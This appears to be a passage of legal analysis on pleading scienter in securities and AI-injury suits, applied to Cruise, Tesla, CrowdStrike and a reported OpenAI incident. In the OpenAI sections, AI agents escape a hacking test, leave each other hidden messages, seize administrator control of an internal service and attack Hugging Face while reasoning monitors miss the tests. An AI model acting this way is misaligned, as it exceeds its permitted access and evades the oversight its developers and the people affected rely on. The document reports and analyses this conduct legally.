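Both companies had warned investors about risks in their technology, and both courts counted the warnings as evidence against scienter. Tesla had said that its complex technology might not progress as quickly as planned. The Ninth Circuit held that such warnings "undermine any inference of scienter". CrowdStrike's annual reports said that its platform might contain errors "that are not detected until after deployment". Pitman also rejected a claim over Sentonas's statement that Falcon "doesn't blue screen endpoints with failed updates", meaning that bad updates do not crash customers' computers. He thought no reasonable investor would have relied on that statement after reading the warnings in the annual reports.

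The reasoning is that an executive who wants to hide a danger will not usually mention it. But lawyers put general warnings into almost every annual report. If 95% of honest chief executives and 95% of dishonest ones run companies that warn "our products may contain defects", the warning is no evidence either way. Now suppose 30% of the honest executives would publish the product's actual failure rate, but only 5% of the dishonest ones would. An honest executive is then six times as likely to publish it, so a judge who had thought honesty and dishonesty equally likely should, after seeing the rate published, put the odds of dishonesty at 1 to 6.

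A court should also treat a warning as evidence against a deception only if the warning makes that deception less likely. Tesla's warnings about delay are directly relevant to whether Musk was honest about schedules, but they are poor evidence that he was honest about safety. The Ninth Circuit did not separate the two. CrowdStrike warned that errors might escape detection, but that happens even at careful companies, so an investor would not have learned from the warning that CrowdStrike sent out some updates without trying them first.

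In the Alphabet and Facebook cases, risk warnings helped the investors because the companies had described something that had already happened as only a possibility. CrowdStrike more carefully said that it had already "experienced" interruptions and outages. An AI developer's warning that "our safeguards may fail" could therefore help an executive who knew of no failure, but hurt an executive who had just read a report of a serious failure.

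### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, was worth about $30 billion in early 2021. GM's shareholders later alleged that GM and Cruise executives had exaggerated what Cruise's cars could do. Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in Michigan ruled on the motions to dismiss in March 2025 (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, available on FindLaw).

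The judge dismissed the claims over the phrase "fully driverless". Cruise employed about 1.5 workers per car, and they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. But GM had consistently explained that the phrase meant there was no driver in the car, and Cruise had disclosed that it used remote staff.

Kumar also dismissed the claims over statements that the cars were safer than human drivers. The investors calculated that if every driver crashed as often as Cruise's cars did, cars would hit more than 27 children a day, but they did not say how many children human drivers hit. Their figure lacked a baseline, as the 180 psychosis reports about Larkspur would without the 100 expected for a harmless chatbot. Public crash statistics might have provided one.

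The investors had more success challenging the label "Level 4", which comes from an engineering standard. A Level 4 car must do all the driving itself in the conditions it was designed for, and bring itself to a safe stop when it cannot continue. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, later acknowledged that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4 percent of the time, and former employees said that cars regularly got stranded in traffic. Kumar held that these facts plausibly contradicted the label.

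Several executives had used it, and Kumar considered each one's knowledge separately. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Wayne West, allegedly received briefings on every safety assessment rated high or extreme, and monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. Vogt also got a call "almost every night" about malfunctioning cars that staff had to retrieve. Kumar wrote that it would be "naïve" to attribute Vogt's statements to optimism. The evidence against West was weaker, but she found recklessness at least as likely as optimism, which satisfies *Tellabs*.

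GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, received quarterly reports on Cruise's technology and safety, and spoke every week with Vogt's predecessor, Daniel Ammann. Kumar dismissed the Level 4 claim against her because the investors had not alleged facts showing that she learned how often remote staff took over or how often the cars failed to stop safely. Ammann had told investors that the cars ran with "the human out of the loop". Kumar accepted that the investors had adequately alleged that this statement was false, but they had not alleged facts linking Ammann to the data either.

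Kumar may have been too quick to reject the innocent explanation for Vogt. She noted that the engineering standard allows for remote staff, but did not discuss whether he might honestly have thought that a Level 4 car could have some remote help. Pitman gave CrowdStrike's executives the benefit of a similar doubt. Vogt's position was harder to defend, though, because remote staff had allegedly told cars to reverse or make U-turns, and the engineering standard requires the car to do "the entire" driving task.

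### What Cruise said after the crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

Vogt knew about the dragging within hours. A law firm's report, which Cruise later released, found that he had asked to approve "the final cut of any video or media statement". Throughout the next day Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and it circulated a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise publicly admitted the dragging on 24 October, when California suspended its permit.

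The defendants suggested that Vogt and Cruise had only wanted to focus on investigating the crash and talking to regulators. That might explain silence, but Kumar saw no legitimate reason for them to keep giving an account they knew was misleading. She allowed the claims against Vogt and Cruise. Their statements to reporters counted even though they weren't speaking to GM's shareholders, because analysts would have used the same news to value GM.

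Kumar dismissed the last claims against GM and its executives in February 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by GM's lawyers. She had earlier let those claims proceed because the defendants had challenged them too late. The claims concerned statements that Cruise could already run a revenue-generating robotaxi business without more research. GM's executives had not made those statements, as Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) explains. The investors then asked to proceed as a class, *GM Investors Seek Cert. In Cruise AV Securities Fraud Suit* (Kim, 2026) reports. Cruise opposes this and argues that the lead plaintiffs lack standing to sue, according to Law360's *Cruise Says GM Investors Can't Pursue Robotaxi Fraud Suit*.

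### What separates the claims that survived

| Statement | Evidence of knowledge | Innocent explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: the software is "capable of zero intervention drives" | Musk's engineering role and two former employees | He had said that he still had to intervene | Dismissed |
| Tesla: dates for full autonomy | Letters to a regulator and share sales | He was extrapolating, and he needed cash for Twitter | Dismissed |
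| CrowdStrike: it meets federal security requirements | A video about understaffing, and certificates that somebody senior signed | The executives thought the company complied | Plausibly misleading, but dismissed for lack of scienter |
| Cruise: the cars are Level 4 (Vogt and West) | Safety briefings and monthly reports on remote help | Optimism in a fast-moving industry | Went forward |
| Cruise: the cars are Level 4 (Barra) | Quarterly board reports and weekly calls | She did not know how often remote staff took over | Dismissed |
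| Cruise: the car stopped after the impact | Vogt knew of the dragging and had asked to approve media statements | He was busy with the investigation | Went forward |

Kumar compared the Cruise suit with the one against Tesla. She pointed out that Tesla's investors had not identified any documents showing Musk that the software needed a driver's help, whereas Cruise's investors had described the reports that reached Vogt and West. But the suits also differed in their judges, their products and the words the executives used, and any of these could have affected the result.

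The comparison between Vogt and Barra is more informative because they made the same claim about the same cars, and the same judge applied the same law to both. The main difference was that the investors could describe reports that Vogt received about the particular facts that made the claim false. The results for "Level 4" and "fully driverless" are informative for a similar reason. Remote staff helped the cars just as often whichever term an executive used, but only "Level 4" had a technical definition that this help could contradict.

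The claim about the crash was probably the strongest, because Vogt knew about the event and the statement left out the worst part of it. An AI developer may face the same risk in the days after an incident, when its executives have just learned the details and reporters are asking what happened. If Dosewell's chief executive read the hospital's letter on Monday and told reporters on Tuesday that the nurse had caught the overdose in time, she would struggle to offer an innocent explanation for her statement.

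These cases cannot establish a firm rule. The Tesla ruling is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent even in the Ninth Circuit, and trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts. Pitman also had to follow Fifth Circuit law that discounts confidential witnesses, whereas Kumar relied on them heavily. Cruise's investors have only survived a motion to dismiss, as Boston Scientific's investors did before losing once the company's records came out.

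Cruise's investors also had unusually good evidence. A whistleblower had written a detailed email about stranded cars, and Cruise had released its law firm's findings about Vogt. Without those findings, the investors could still have cited a misleading press statement, but they would have had much less evidence that Vogt controlled it.

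## Would the allegations now made against OpenAI meet the standard?

*Tellabs* does not govern California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed it in state court on 16 November 2026, on the state's behalf and under state law, so he does not have to plead a strong inference of scienter. His allegations are still unproven, except where OpenAI has confirmed them. But an investor suing a developer would face a similar question about whether it knew that its assurances about safety were false, and Bonta's allegations are specific enough to assess under the *Tellabs* standard.

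### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's reply

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Bonta puts the number at about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test and said they had reached five customer datasets.

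In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight, but that it "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. He asks the court to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance and to penalise the company for misleading people about its testing.

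Bonta also relies on other incidents. According to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but it told his office there had been more than 80. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the targets Bonta names, including the Wikimedia Foundation and OpenAI's own password store.

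Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and says OpenAI sent back mostly public material and redacted documents, but OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the company has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Pusateri also said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. Other labs may well have the same problem, but that doesn't affect whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

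### The same facts in an investor's complaint

Suppose an OpenAI executive told an investment fund on 9 July 2026, "We run all our tests under constant oversight," and the fund bought OpenAI shares privately the next day. The fund now sues under section 10(b), using Bonta's allegations and OpenAI's published accounts of events. The fund, the executive and the quotation are invented. The date helps the fund's case because OpenAI's staff had already seen several signs of trouble, but the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July, had not begun.

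The example's quotation is invented because Bonta's introduction paraphrases the assurance without giving the speaker, date or exact words, all of which an investor must supply. The public record offers two weaker substitutes. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on severe risks. The policy has fixed wording, but a judge may read it as a statement of what OpenAI intends to do, not what it is doing. OpenAI (2026) also wrote on 21 July that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment", but the same announcement disclosed that agents had got out, so it could hardly have misled anyone about whether they could.

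Most of the fund's dated evidence would come from two documents OpenAI published in August, a technical report and a summary titled *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table sorts the main allegations by what the fund could plead about each.

| Allegation | Date | Source | Who knew, as far as the source shows | Does it contradict "constant oversight"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
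| Agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | About 26 May | OpenAI | An unnamed internal team | Partly, because staff saw it but the agents kept going |
| A security alert led to one of the tests, and staff let it continue | 27 June | OpenAI | On-call staff | Weakly, because somebody was watching |
| Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | 5 July | OpenAI | Incident responders | Partly, because they had held it since late June |
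| OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not cover these tests | Before and during the attack | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI | Nobody until 20 July | Yes, but it came after the assurance |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | Not stated | California Attorney General | Not stated | Depends on how quickly staff noticed |
| OpenAI answered the subpoenas incompletely | After 30 September | California Attorney General | Not stated | No |

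The fund's best evidence that the assurance was false is a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works and flag signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

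The company could answer that "oversight" does not have to mean this particular kind, since other monitoring was running and produced alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. But an investor who hears that oversight is constant would not expect the company to miss an attack lasting more than two days. A judge would probably find that the fund had adequately pleaded a false statement, and the harder question would be what the executive knew.

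### Signs that OpenAI "ignored or missed"

Bonta's phrase covers both ignoring a sign, which requires having seen it, and missing it. He can leave open which one happened because he does not have to prove fraud. If the fund copied his wording, it would be giving the judge an innocent explanation in its own complaint.

His allegation that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" has a similar weakness. The purpose of the tests was to find out how dangerous the models were, so an honest developer would also have known they were dangerous. The allegation might be good evidence that the developer should have taken more care, but it does not suggest that the executive knew nobody was watching.

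The early signs also may have reached different groups: one team noticed the messages in May, and on-call staff handled the alert in June. The on-call staff traced the alert to a test in which agents were using a shared service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered.

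The fund would ask how the leaders could have missed something their own responders had found the week before. Most likely, nobody told them. OpenAI has said that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack, and poor escalation is usually negligence. It would be more serious if someone had told the leaders and they had chosen not to ask further, but that does not appear in any published account.

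### Grounds for belief, and whose account to trust

Bonta states at the start of his complaint that he alleges all its facts "based on information and belief". The fund would have to give its grounds for each belief.

The fund could easily do this for the events of May to July by citing OpenAI's own reports. For the 80 incidents, it would have only Bonta's description of what OpenAI told him. Some judges disregard allegations that investors copy from another lawsuit unless the investors' lawyers have checked them independently, and the fund's lawyers could not check this allegation without the state's files.

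If the fund relied on OpenAI's reports, it could not quote the June alert and leave out the sentence about what the leaders did not know, though the judge would not have to believe that sentence. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, warned judges not to accept a company's version of events merely to contradict facts that investors have properly pleaded. But the fund has no contrary fact to plead. Although it can say that OpenAI's account is self-serving, it cannot name anyone who told the executive.

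### More than 80 incidents, known by when?

The 80 incidents help the fund only if OpenAI knew of them by 9 July. It may have found many of them after the attack, when it searched the records of millions of past runs using monitors it had improved with hindsight. An escape that happened in March but was discovered in September could not have influenced what an executive believed in July.

The count doesn't show how closely OpenAI was watching, either. Eighty incidents would suggest that containment failed but oversight worked if staff noticed each escape within minutes and stopped it, or that nobody was watching if the escapes went on for days. The fund would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran.

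The gap between 80 incidents and the 27 that OpenAI disclosed might support a different claim. Suppose an executive told a buyer in October that the company had published every incident it knew of, when she already had a list of 80. Her statement would be about the number of incidents, so the list would directly contradict it. The fund could not use this argument because it bought in July, before the statement was made.

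### When OpenAI learned of the attack

Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's account, it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report gives a more complicated sequence. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI's own security alert exposed the agents' activity, and on 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

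In other accounts, too, OpenAI discovered the incident late. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites unnamed sources who told Reuters that OpenAI had no idea what had happened until after Hugging Face contained the attack. Even the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow nonprofits allege that OpenAI did not discover the incident until days later.

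This evidence helps OpenAI, especially the inquiry on 17 July. A company that knew its own agents were responsible would have had little reason to ask the victim whether its data was safe. But the evidence shows only that OpenAI did not know about the attack. The fund claims that the executive knew about the poor oversight that made the attack possible, and she could have known about that without knowing that anyone had attacked Hugging Face.

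Another nonprofit was less careful about this distinction, or at least bolder. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the nonprofit's suit, filed in a California court in September, alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. The events of late May and early July give that allegation some support, because they show that somebody at OpenAI knew of some misbehaviour, but they don't show that any one person knew how far it went.

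### The two explanations compared

The fund's best case is that the executive was reckless. By 9 July, OpenAI had received three warnings in about six weeks. The last was hard to miss, because the agents' activity had knocked an internal service offline and investigators had found that agents had taken control of it. Two days after the tests restarted, the executive chose to reassure an investor about oversight. Either she knew what had just happened, or she spoke without asking anyone what the monitors covered. Somebody at OpenAI must also have known that the reasoning monitors did not cover these tests, because the gap came from OpenAI's own setup, not from anything the agents concealed.

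OpenAI's best answer is that if she was told anything, it was that the company had found a problem and fixed it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed after the July outage that its repairs had worked. It had removed the agents' access, closed the weakness they had used and reported it to the software's maker. An executive who heard this might have taken it as proof that oversight was working. The decision to restart the tests also fits this explanation, because managers who expected the agents to escape again would have been risking a public disaster for some test results.

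Bonta would reply that OpenAI took that risk because it put growth ahead of safety. People do take such gambles, as Posner's embezzler did at the racetrack. But many honest companies are in a hurry, so a general culture of haste is weak evidence of what a particular executive believed on a particular day.

On the published facts, OpenAI's explanation is more convincing, and a judge applying *Tellabs* should dismiss the fund's claim. The fund has evidence that oversight was poor and that various employees had seen parts of the problem, but no report, meeting or message that connects any of this to the executive. It is in a similar position to GM's investors, who showed that Cruise's remote staff often took over from the cars but not that Mary Barra knew how often. The claim against the company would fail for the same reason, unless the fund can show that someone who knew about the gap helped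 prepare the assurance.

The result is closer than it might seem, though, and depends heavily on when the executive spoke. If she had spoken in early May, before any of the signs appeared, the fund would have almost no case. If she had spoken late on 20 July, after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack but before it told the public, the fund would have a strong case. OpenAI says its teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response, so a senior executive would probably have known by then.

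### Three documents that could change the result

Even without a confession, any one of the following three records could be enough for the fund to meet the standard. The records are invented, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI has them. Records like these could come out in California's own case, where the federal discovery stay does not apply.

One possibility is a briefing to the executive, dated 6 July, stating that agents have been reaching the internet since May, that staff discovered the full extent only because a service crashed, and that the tests will restart the next day with no extra monitoring. She replies, "Understood, go ahead." The briefing would show that she had been told what the separate groups knew three days before she spoke. She could still say that she trusted the repairs, but that would not be a reasonable defence, because she promised that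 somebody was always watching, not that the agents could not escape.

The fund might do even better with an email exchange about the wording. On 8 July, an employee preparing notes for the meeting asks the head of testing whether the executive can say "constant oversight". He answers, "Not for the hacking tests. The reasoning monitors don't run on those." The executive writes back, "Leave it in." Even if no agent had ever escaped, this exchange would show that she knew the statement was false. If she had only been copied in and never replied, she might not have read it. The knowledge of the employee who left the phrase in would then matter more, because it could count as the company's.

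A monthly incident log could also change the result. Suppose the executive received one on 1 July that listed 31 losses of control so far that year and how long each had lasted before anyone noticed. Unlike Bonta's figure of 80, the log would show that she knew of these incidents before she spoke. If staff had typically taken four days to notice, she could not honestly have called the oversight constant, but if they had typically taken two minutes, the log would help OpenAI.

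## Could the standard be extended to injury claims about AI?

Congress could require people injured by an AI system to plead a strong inference that its developer knew of the danger. Federal judges could not add that requirement on their own, and a state could enforce it only in its own courts. Even if Congress enacted the requirement, it would not affect most injury claims, because they do not depend on what the developer knew.

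### Why judges cannot do it

The Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped lower federal courts from demanding more detailed complaints in kinds of lawsuit they thought burdensome. In *Leatherman v. Tarrant County* (1993), homeowners sued over drug raids in Texas and blamed poor police training. The Fifth Circuit required detailed facts to support that claim. The Supreme Court held that Rule 8's "short and plain statement" was enough, because Rule 9(b) requires particularity for fraud and mistake and does not mention suits against local governments. It ruled similarly on job discrimination suits in *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002) and prisoners' suits in *Jones v. Bock* (2007).

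*Crawford-El v. Britton* (1998) is closer to the question of what an AI developer knew, because it concerned a defendant's motive. A prisoner said an official had misdirected boxes of his legal papers to punish him for speaking to the press. The appeals court in Washington required clear and convincing evidence of that motive, partly because such accusations are easy to make and hard to disprove. The Supreme Court rejected the requirement by five votes to four and left changes of that kind to Congress and the rule-making process.

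*Iqbal* requires plaintiffs to plead facts that make a state of mind plausible. Critics could object that the Court ignored its own advice by imposing this requirement, but it applies to every kind of claim, and the Court presented it as a reading of the existing rules. The requirement is also much easier to meet than the *Tellabs* standard. If the family of the child injured because of Dosewell sought punitive damages in federal court, they would have to plead facts making it plausible that a senior executive consciously disregarded the danger. The judge could not dismiss their claim merely because an innocent explanation seemed somewhat more likely.

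The Supreme Court could amend Rule 9 to add AI injury claims to those that must be pleaded with particularity. It normally acts on the advice of committees of judges and lawyers, and Congress has at least seven months to block an amendment.

### State pleading rules in federal court

Most injury claims arise under state law, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Berk v. Choy* (2026) greatly limits what a state legislature could achieve by extending the standard to them. Harold Berk fractured his ankle on a trip to Delaware and alleged that his doctor and hospital staff treated it negligently. Delaware does not allow a malpractice suit unless a medical professional signs an affidavit that there are reasonable grounds to believe each defendant was negligent. Berk sued in federal court, could not find a doctor to sign, and lost in the trial court and the court of appeals.

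The Supreme Court reversed those rulings in January 2026. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that when a valid federal rule answers the question in dispute, a federal court applies it, however important the state's law is. Rule 8 requires only a statement of the claim, so by implication it bars courts from requiring evidence too. Unless the Federal Rules single out a type of claim, Rule 8 "sets a ceiling" on what a plaintiff must provide about the merits at the start.

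Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but thought Barrett had read too much into Rule 8's silence. That objection would be weaker in a case about a state law requiring a strong inference of knowledge, because Rule 9(b) says that a plaintiff may allege knowledge "generally". The law firm Benesch expects plaintiffs to use *Berk* against state anti-SLAPP statutes too, which let defendants demand evidence early in suits over speech.

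If Ohio required a strong inference of knowledge in AI injury cases, an Ohio family could avoid the requirement by suing a California developer in federal court. Federal courts hear suits between citizens of different states if enough money is at stake. If the family sued in an Ohio court, the developer could usually move the case to federal court, but it would then lose the benefit of Ohio's rule. The rule would matter most to families who could not use federal court. A family that also sued the local hospital would usually be one of them, because the family and the hospital would be citizens of the same state.

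A state could get around *Berk* by changing the claim. If Ohio made developers liable only for reckless conduct, a federal court would have to apply that limit, because it defines who owes damages. The judge would still use the federal pleading rules to decide whether the family had adequately alleged recklessness. The recklessness requirement might help the developer more than any pleading rule, since it would also apply at trial.

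### The Y2K Act

Congress can override the Federal Rules by statute, and it has already applied the words "strong inference" to claims about faulty software in the *Y2K Act*, which became law in July 1999. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Congress expected the failures to cause a great deal of litigation, "much of it insubstantial", that would divert money and engineers from repairs.

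Section 8 of the Act required plaintiffs to file up to three statements with a complaint. Anyone asking for damages had to explain their nature and amount. Anyone alleging a material defect had to describe how it showed itself and give facts supporting the conclusion that it was material. And if a claim could succeed "only on proof that the defendant acted with a particular state of mind", the plaintiff had to give facts giving rise to a strong inference of that state of mind.

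The last requirement closely followed the PSLRA, but it applied to each element of the claim rather than to each act or omission, and it did not repeat the word "particularity". The Y2K Act also had no general stay of discovery while a motion to dismiss was pending. Instead, a buyer normally had to notify the seller before suing and wait 30 days for an answer, then another 60 if the seller offered a repair or mediation. If the buyer sued without doing so, the seller could have discovery halted for the same period. The Act applied in state courts as well as federal ones, so a plaintiff could not avoid it by suing in state court.

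A similar law for AI might face a constitutional challenge if it governed procedure in state courts. In *Jinks v. Richland County* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that extended a deadline in state courts, but it did not decide whether Congress has unlimited power over their procedure. Congress could avoid most of this difficulty by creating a federal claim for AI injuries and confining it to federal courts.

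Congress also excluded claims for personal injury and wrongful death from the Y2K Act. If a hospital device had misread the date and killed a patient, the family could have sued under the ordinary rules. The Act did not cover government enforcement suits either. Nearly all of it, including the pleading section, excluded claims under the securities laws, which already had the PSLRA.

However, the definition of personal injury included emotional distress only in connection with a physical injury. Someone who suffered distress alone could apparently have been subject to the pleading rule if her claim required proof of intent. Copying that definition into an AI law would matter a great deal, because a chatbot can cause serious mental suffering without physically injuring anyone.

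### What counts as a material defect

The rule about material defects would be harder to apply to AI than the rule about state of mind. The Y2K Act defined a material defect as one that "substantially prevents" a product from working as designed or according to its specifications. It excluded a defect in one component of a program that substantially worked as a whole.

Dosewell catches 39 of every 40 dangerous orders, so its developer could argue that the program substantially works and that the defect is not material. The family would answer that a dose checker is designed to catch every dangerous dose, and that missing a tenfold overdose defeats its purpose. The definition does not settle the dispute because it covers how well the product functions but not how badly someone may be hurt. That was reasonable for a law that dealt with cash registers and telephone systems and excluded physical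 injuries. For AI injuries, Congress would need a definition that accounts for both how serious a failure is and how common it is.

The family might also struggle to describe how the system fails. A program that rejects every credit card expiring in 2000 fails the same way each time, so a shopkeeper can easily describe the fault. An AI system may approve a dangerous dose one day and catch the same dose the next. The family could describe the one order that injured the child, but the pattern of failures that would show whether the fault was material is in the developer's test results, which they would not yet have.

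### Did courts ever test it?

FindLaw's *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits* reported that when the Act passed, some lawyers expected its strong-inference clause to produce early motions like those in securities cases. A year later, the General Accounting Office's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) found 95 suits that had raised year-2000 issues. Only 42 were recent enough for the Act to apply, and someone had invoked it in 18 of those.

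The parties in those 18 cases mostly argued about other parts of the Act. Ten cases involved disputes over whether a state or federal court should hear them, ten involved the limits on class actions, and six involved mediation or similar procedures. GAO mentioned the pleading requirements only among the Act's other provisions. It warned that it might have missed some cases, and it could not count disputes that the parties settled during the notice period, before anyone sued.

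There is little record of the strong-inference clause being used since. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists only one related decision under the U.S. Code's *Pleading requirements*, *Medimatch v. Lucent* (2000). The clause is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, but the Act covers only failures before 2003.

One of GAO's 18 cases shows that other provisions could decide a suit even when the buyer accused the seller of knowing about the defect. Lewis Tree Service paid AT&T $41,532 for a telephone system in 1994. It alleged that AT&T and its successor, Lucent, knew that the equipment could not handle dates after 1999. Koeltl (2002), in *Lewis Tree Service, Inc. v. Lucent Technologies Inc*, dismissed the warranty claims because the contract disclaimed all other warranties and the Y2K Act required courts to enforce such terms strictly. He also held that the contract claims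 were too late. The suit began almost two years after Lucent announced on its website, in February 1997, that the equipment was not ready for 2000.

Fraud claims over the date problem were failing even before Congress acted. In *Battling over the Bug*, a survey of the decided cases, Sang (2000) found that most buyers who alleged fraud could not prove that the seller knew of the defect, that it had misrepresented the software, or that they had suffered any damage. In a Michigan case decided a month before the Act became law, a property company had bought a reservation system that could not record bookings for 2000 or later. The company argued that the seller should have known of the defect, but the judge held that this was not enough for fraud.

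This history gives little support to either side of the argument about extending the standard to AI injury claims. The clause did not cause an obvious wave of dismissals, but there were few cases in which it could have, and buyers with weak evidence of the defendant's knowledge were losing even without it.

### Aircraft and emergency medicines

Two other federal laws do apply special pleading rules to physical injuries, and in both of them Congress first took away the ordinary claim.

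The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 protects makers of small aircraft from most suits over accidents that happen more than 18 years after the aircraft's delivery. Replacing a part starts a new 18-year period for that part. One exception applies if the manufacturer knowingly misrepresented required safety information to the Federal Aviation Administration, or concealed or withheld it. The information must be material and causally related to the injury. The victim must plead "with specificity the facts necessary to prove" these elements, and then prove them.

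The exception applies only if the maker deceived the regulator, much as securities fraud requires deceiving investors. Knowledge of a defect is not enough. If a company knew that a fuel valve sticks but reported this fully to the FAA, the exception would not apply.

An AI law modelled on the aviation Act might protect a developer unless it knowingly hid a serious incident from an agency entitled to be told. Families would then need to know what the developer had reported, but SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so a family in California might be unable to plead that a report was false or missing. The new law would need to let victims see the reports, or at least learn whether one existed.

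The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) is stricter. When the health secretary issues a declaration about a public health emergency, the Act gives makers and providers of the listed vaccines, drugs and devices broad immunity from injury suits. The main exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The Act specifies that this is harder to establish than recklessness.

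The plaintiff must plead every element of the claim with particularity, swear to the complaint, and attach medical records and an affidavit from a doctor who did not treat the patient. She generally gets no discovery before the judge rules on a motion to dismiss. At trial she must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

Unlike the PSLRA, the PREP Act does not use the words "strong inference", so it does not expressly require judges to compare guilty and innocent explanations. That difference would rarely help an injured person, who must plead and prove a much worse state of mind. Congress also set up a fund that can compensate people with serious injuries without proof of fault. An AI law that copied the immunity and the pleading rule but not the fund would leave many victims without compensation.

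| Law | Does its pleading rule cover physical injuries? | What must the plaintiff plead about state of mind? | Does a motion to dismiss halt discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSLRA | No | Particular facts giving a strong inference | Generally yes |
| Y2K Act | No | Facts giving a strong inference | No |
| Aviation Act | Yes, under the exception for misleading the FAA | Specific facts showing a knowing deception | No |
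| PREP Act | Yes, if fatal or serious | Wilful misconduct, with particularity | Yes |

### Which injury claims would the rule affect?

If Congress applied the Y2K Act's strong-inference clause to AI injuries, the Dosewell family's claims for strict liability and failure to warn would probably be unaffected, because neither is a claim that can succeed "only" on proof of what the developer actually knew.

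Negligence claims may not be exempt from a strong-inference rule, because courts have disagreed about whether the PSLRA's rule covers them. In *Little Gem Life Sciences v. Orphan Medical* (2008), a securities case about a shareholder vote, the Eighth Circuit applied the rule even though the plaintiff needed to prove only negligence. In *Beck v. Dobrowski* (2009), a similar case, Judge Posner wrote that the rule did not apply because negligence is a failure to meet a standard of care, not a state of mind. Posner's reading fits ordinary language better, since a person can be careless without thinking about the danger. If Congress extended the standard to AI injury claims but wanted to exempt negligence, it would be wise to write that into the law.

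The clause would clearly apply to fraud. If the hospital alleged that a salesman had lied about Dosewell's error rate, it would need facts supporting a strong inference that he knew the true rate or, where the law allows, was reckless about it. The family could face the same requirement if they alleged that the developer had deceived the child's doctors.

Punitive damages are the hardest case, because courts often treat them as a remedy rather than a separate claim. The family could win on negligence without proving any state of mind, so they could argue that the clause did not apply to their request for punitive damages. The Y2K Act dealt with punitive damages separately, requiring clear and convincing evidence and capping them for small businesses. A law would have to mention punitive damages to require a strong inference for them.

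### What the AI bills would require

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would let injured people sue an AI developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a product that was defective and unreasonably dangerous. State attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could also sue. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

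The bill has no special pleading rule, so Rule 8 would govern ordinary claims under it. The plaintiff would have to meet the usual civil standard of proof. The developer would be liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if it had taken all possible care.

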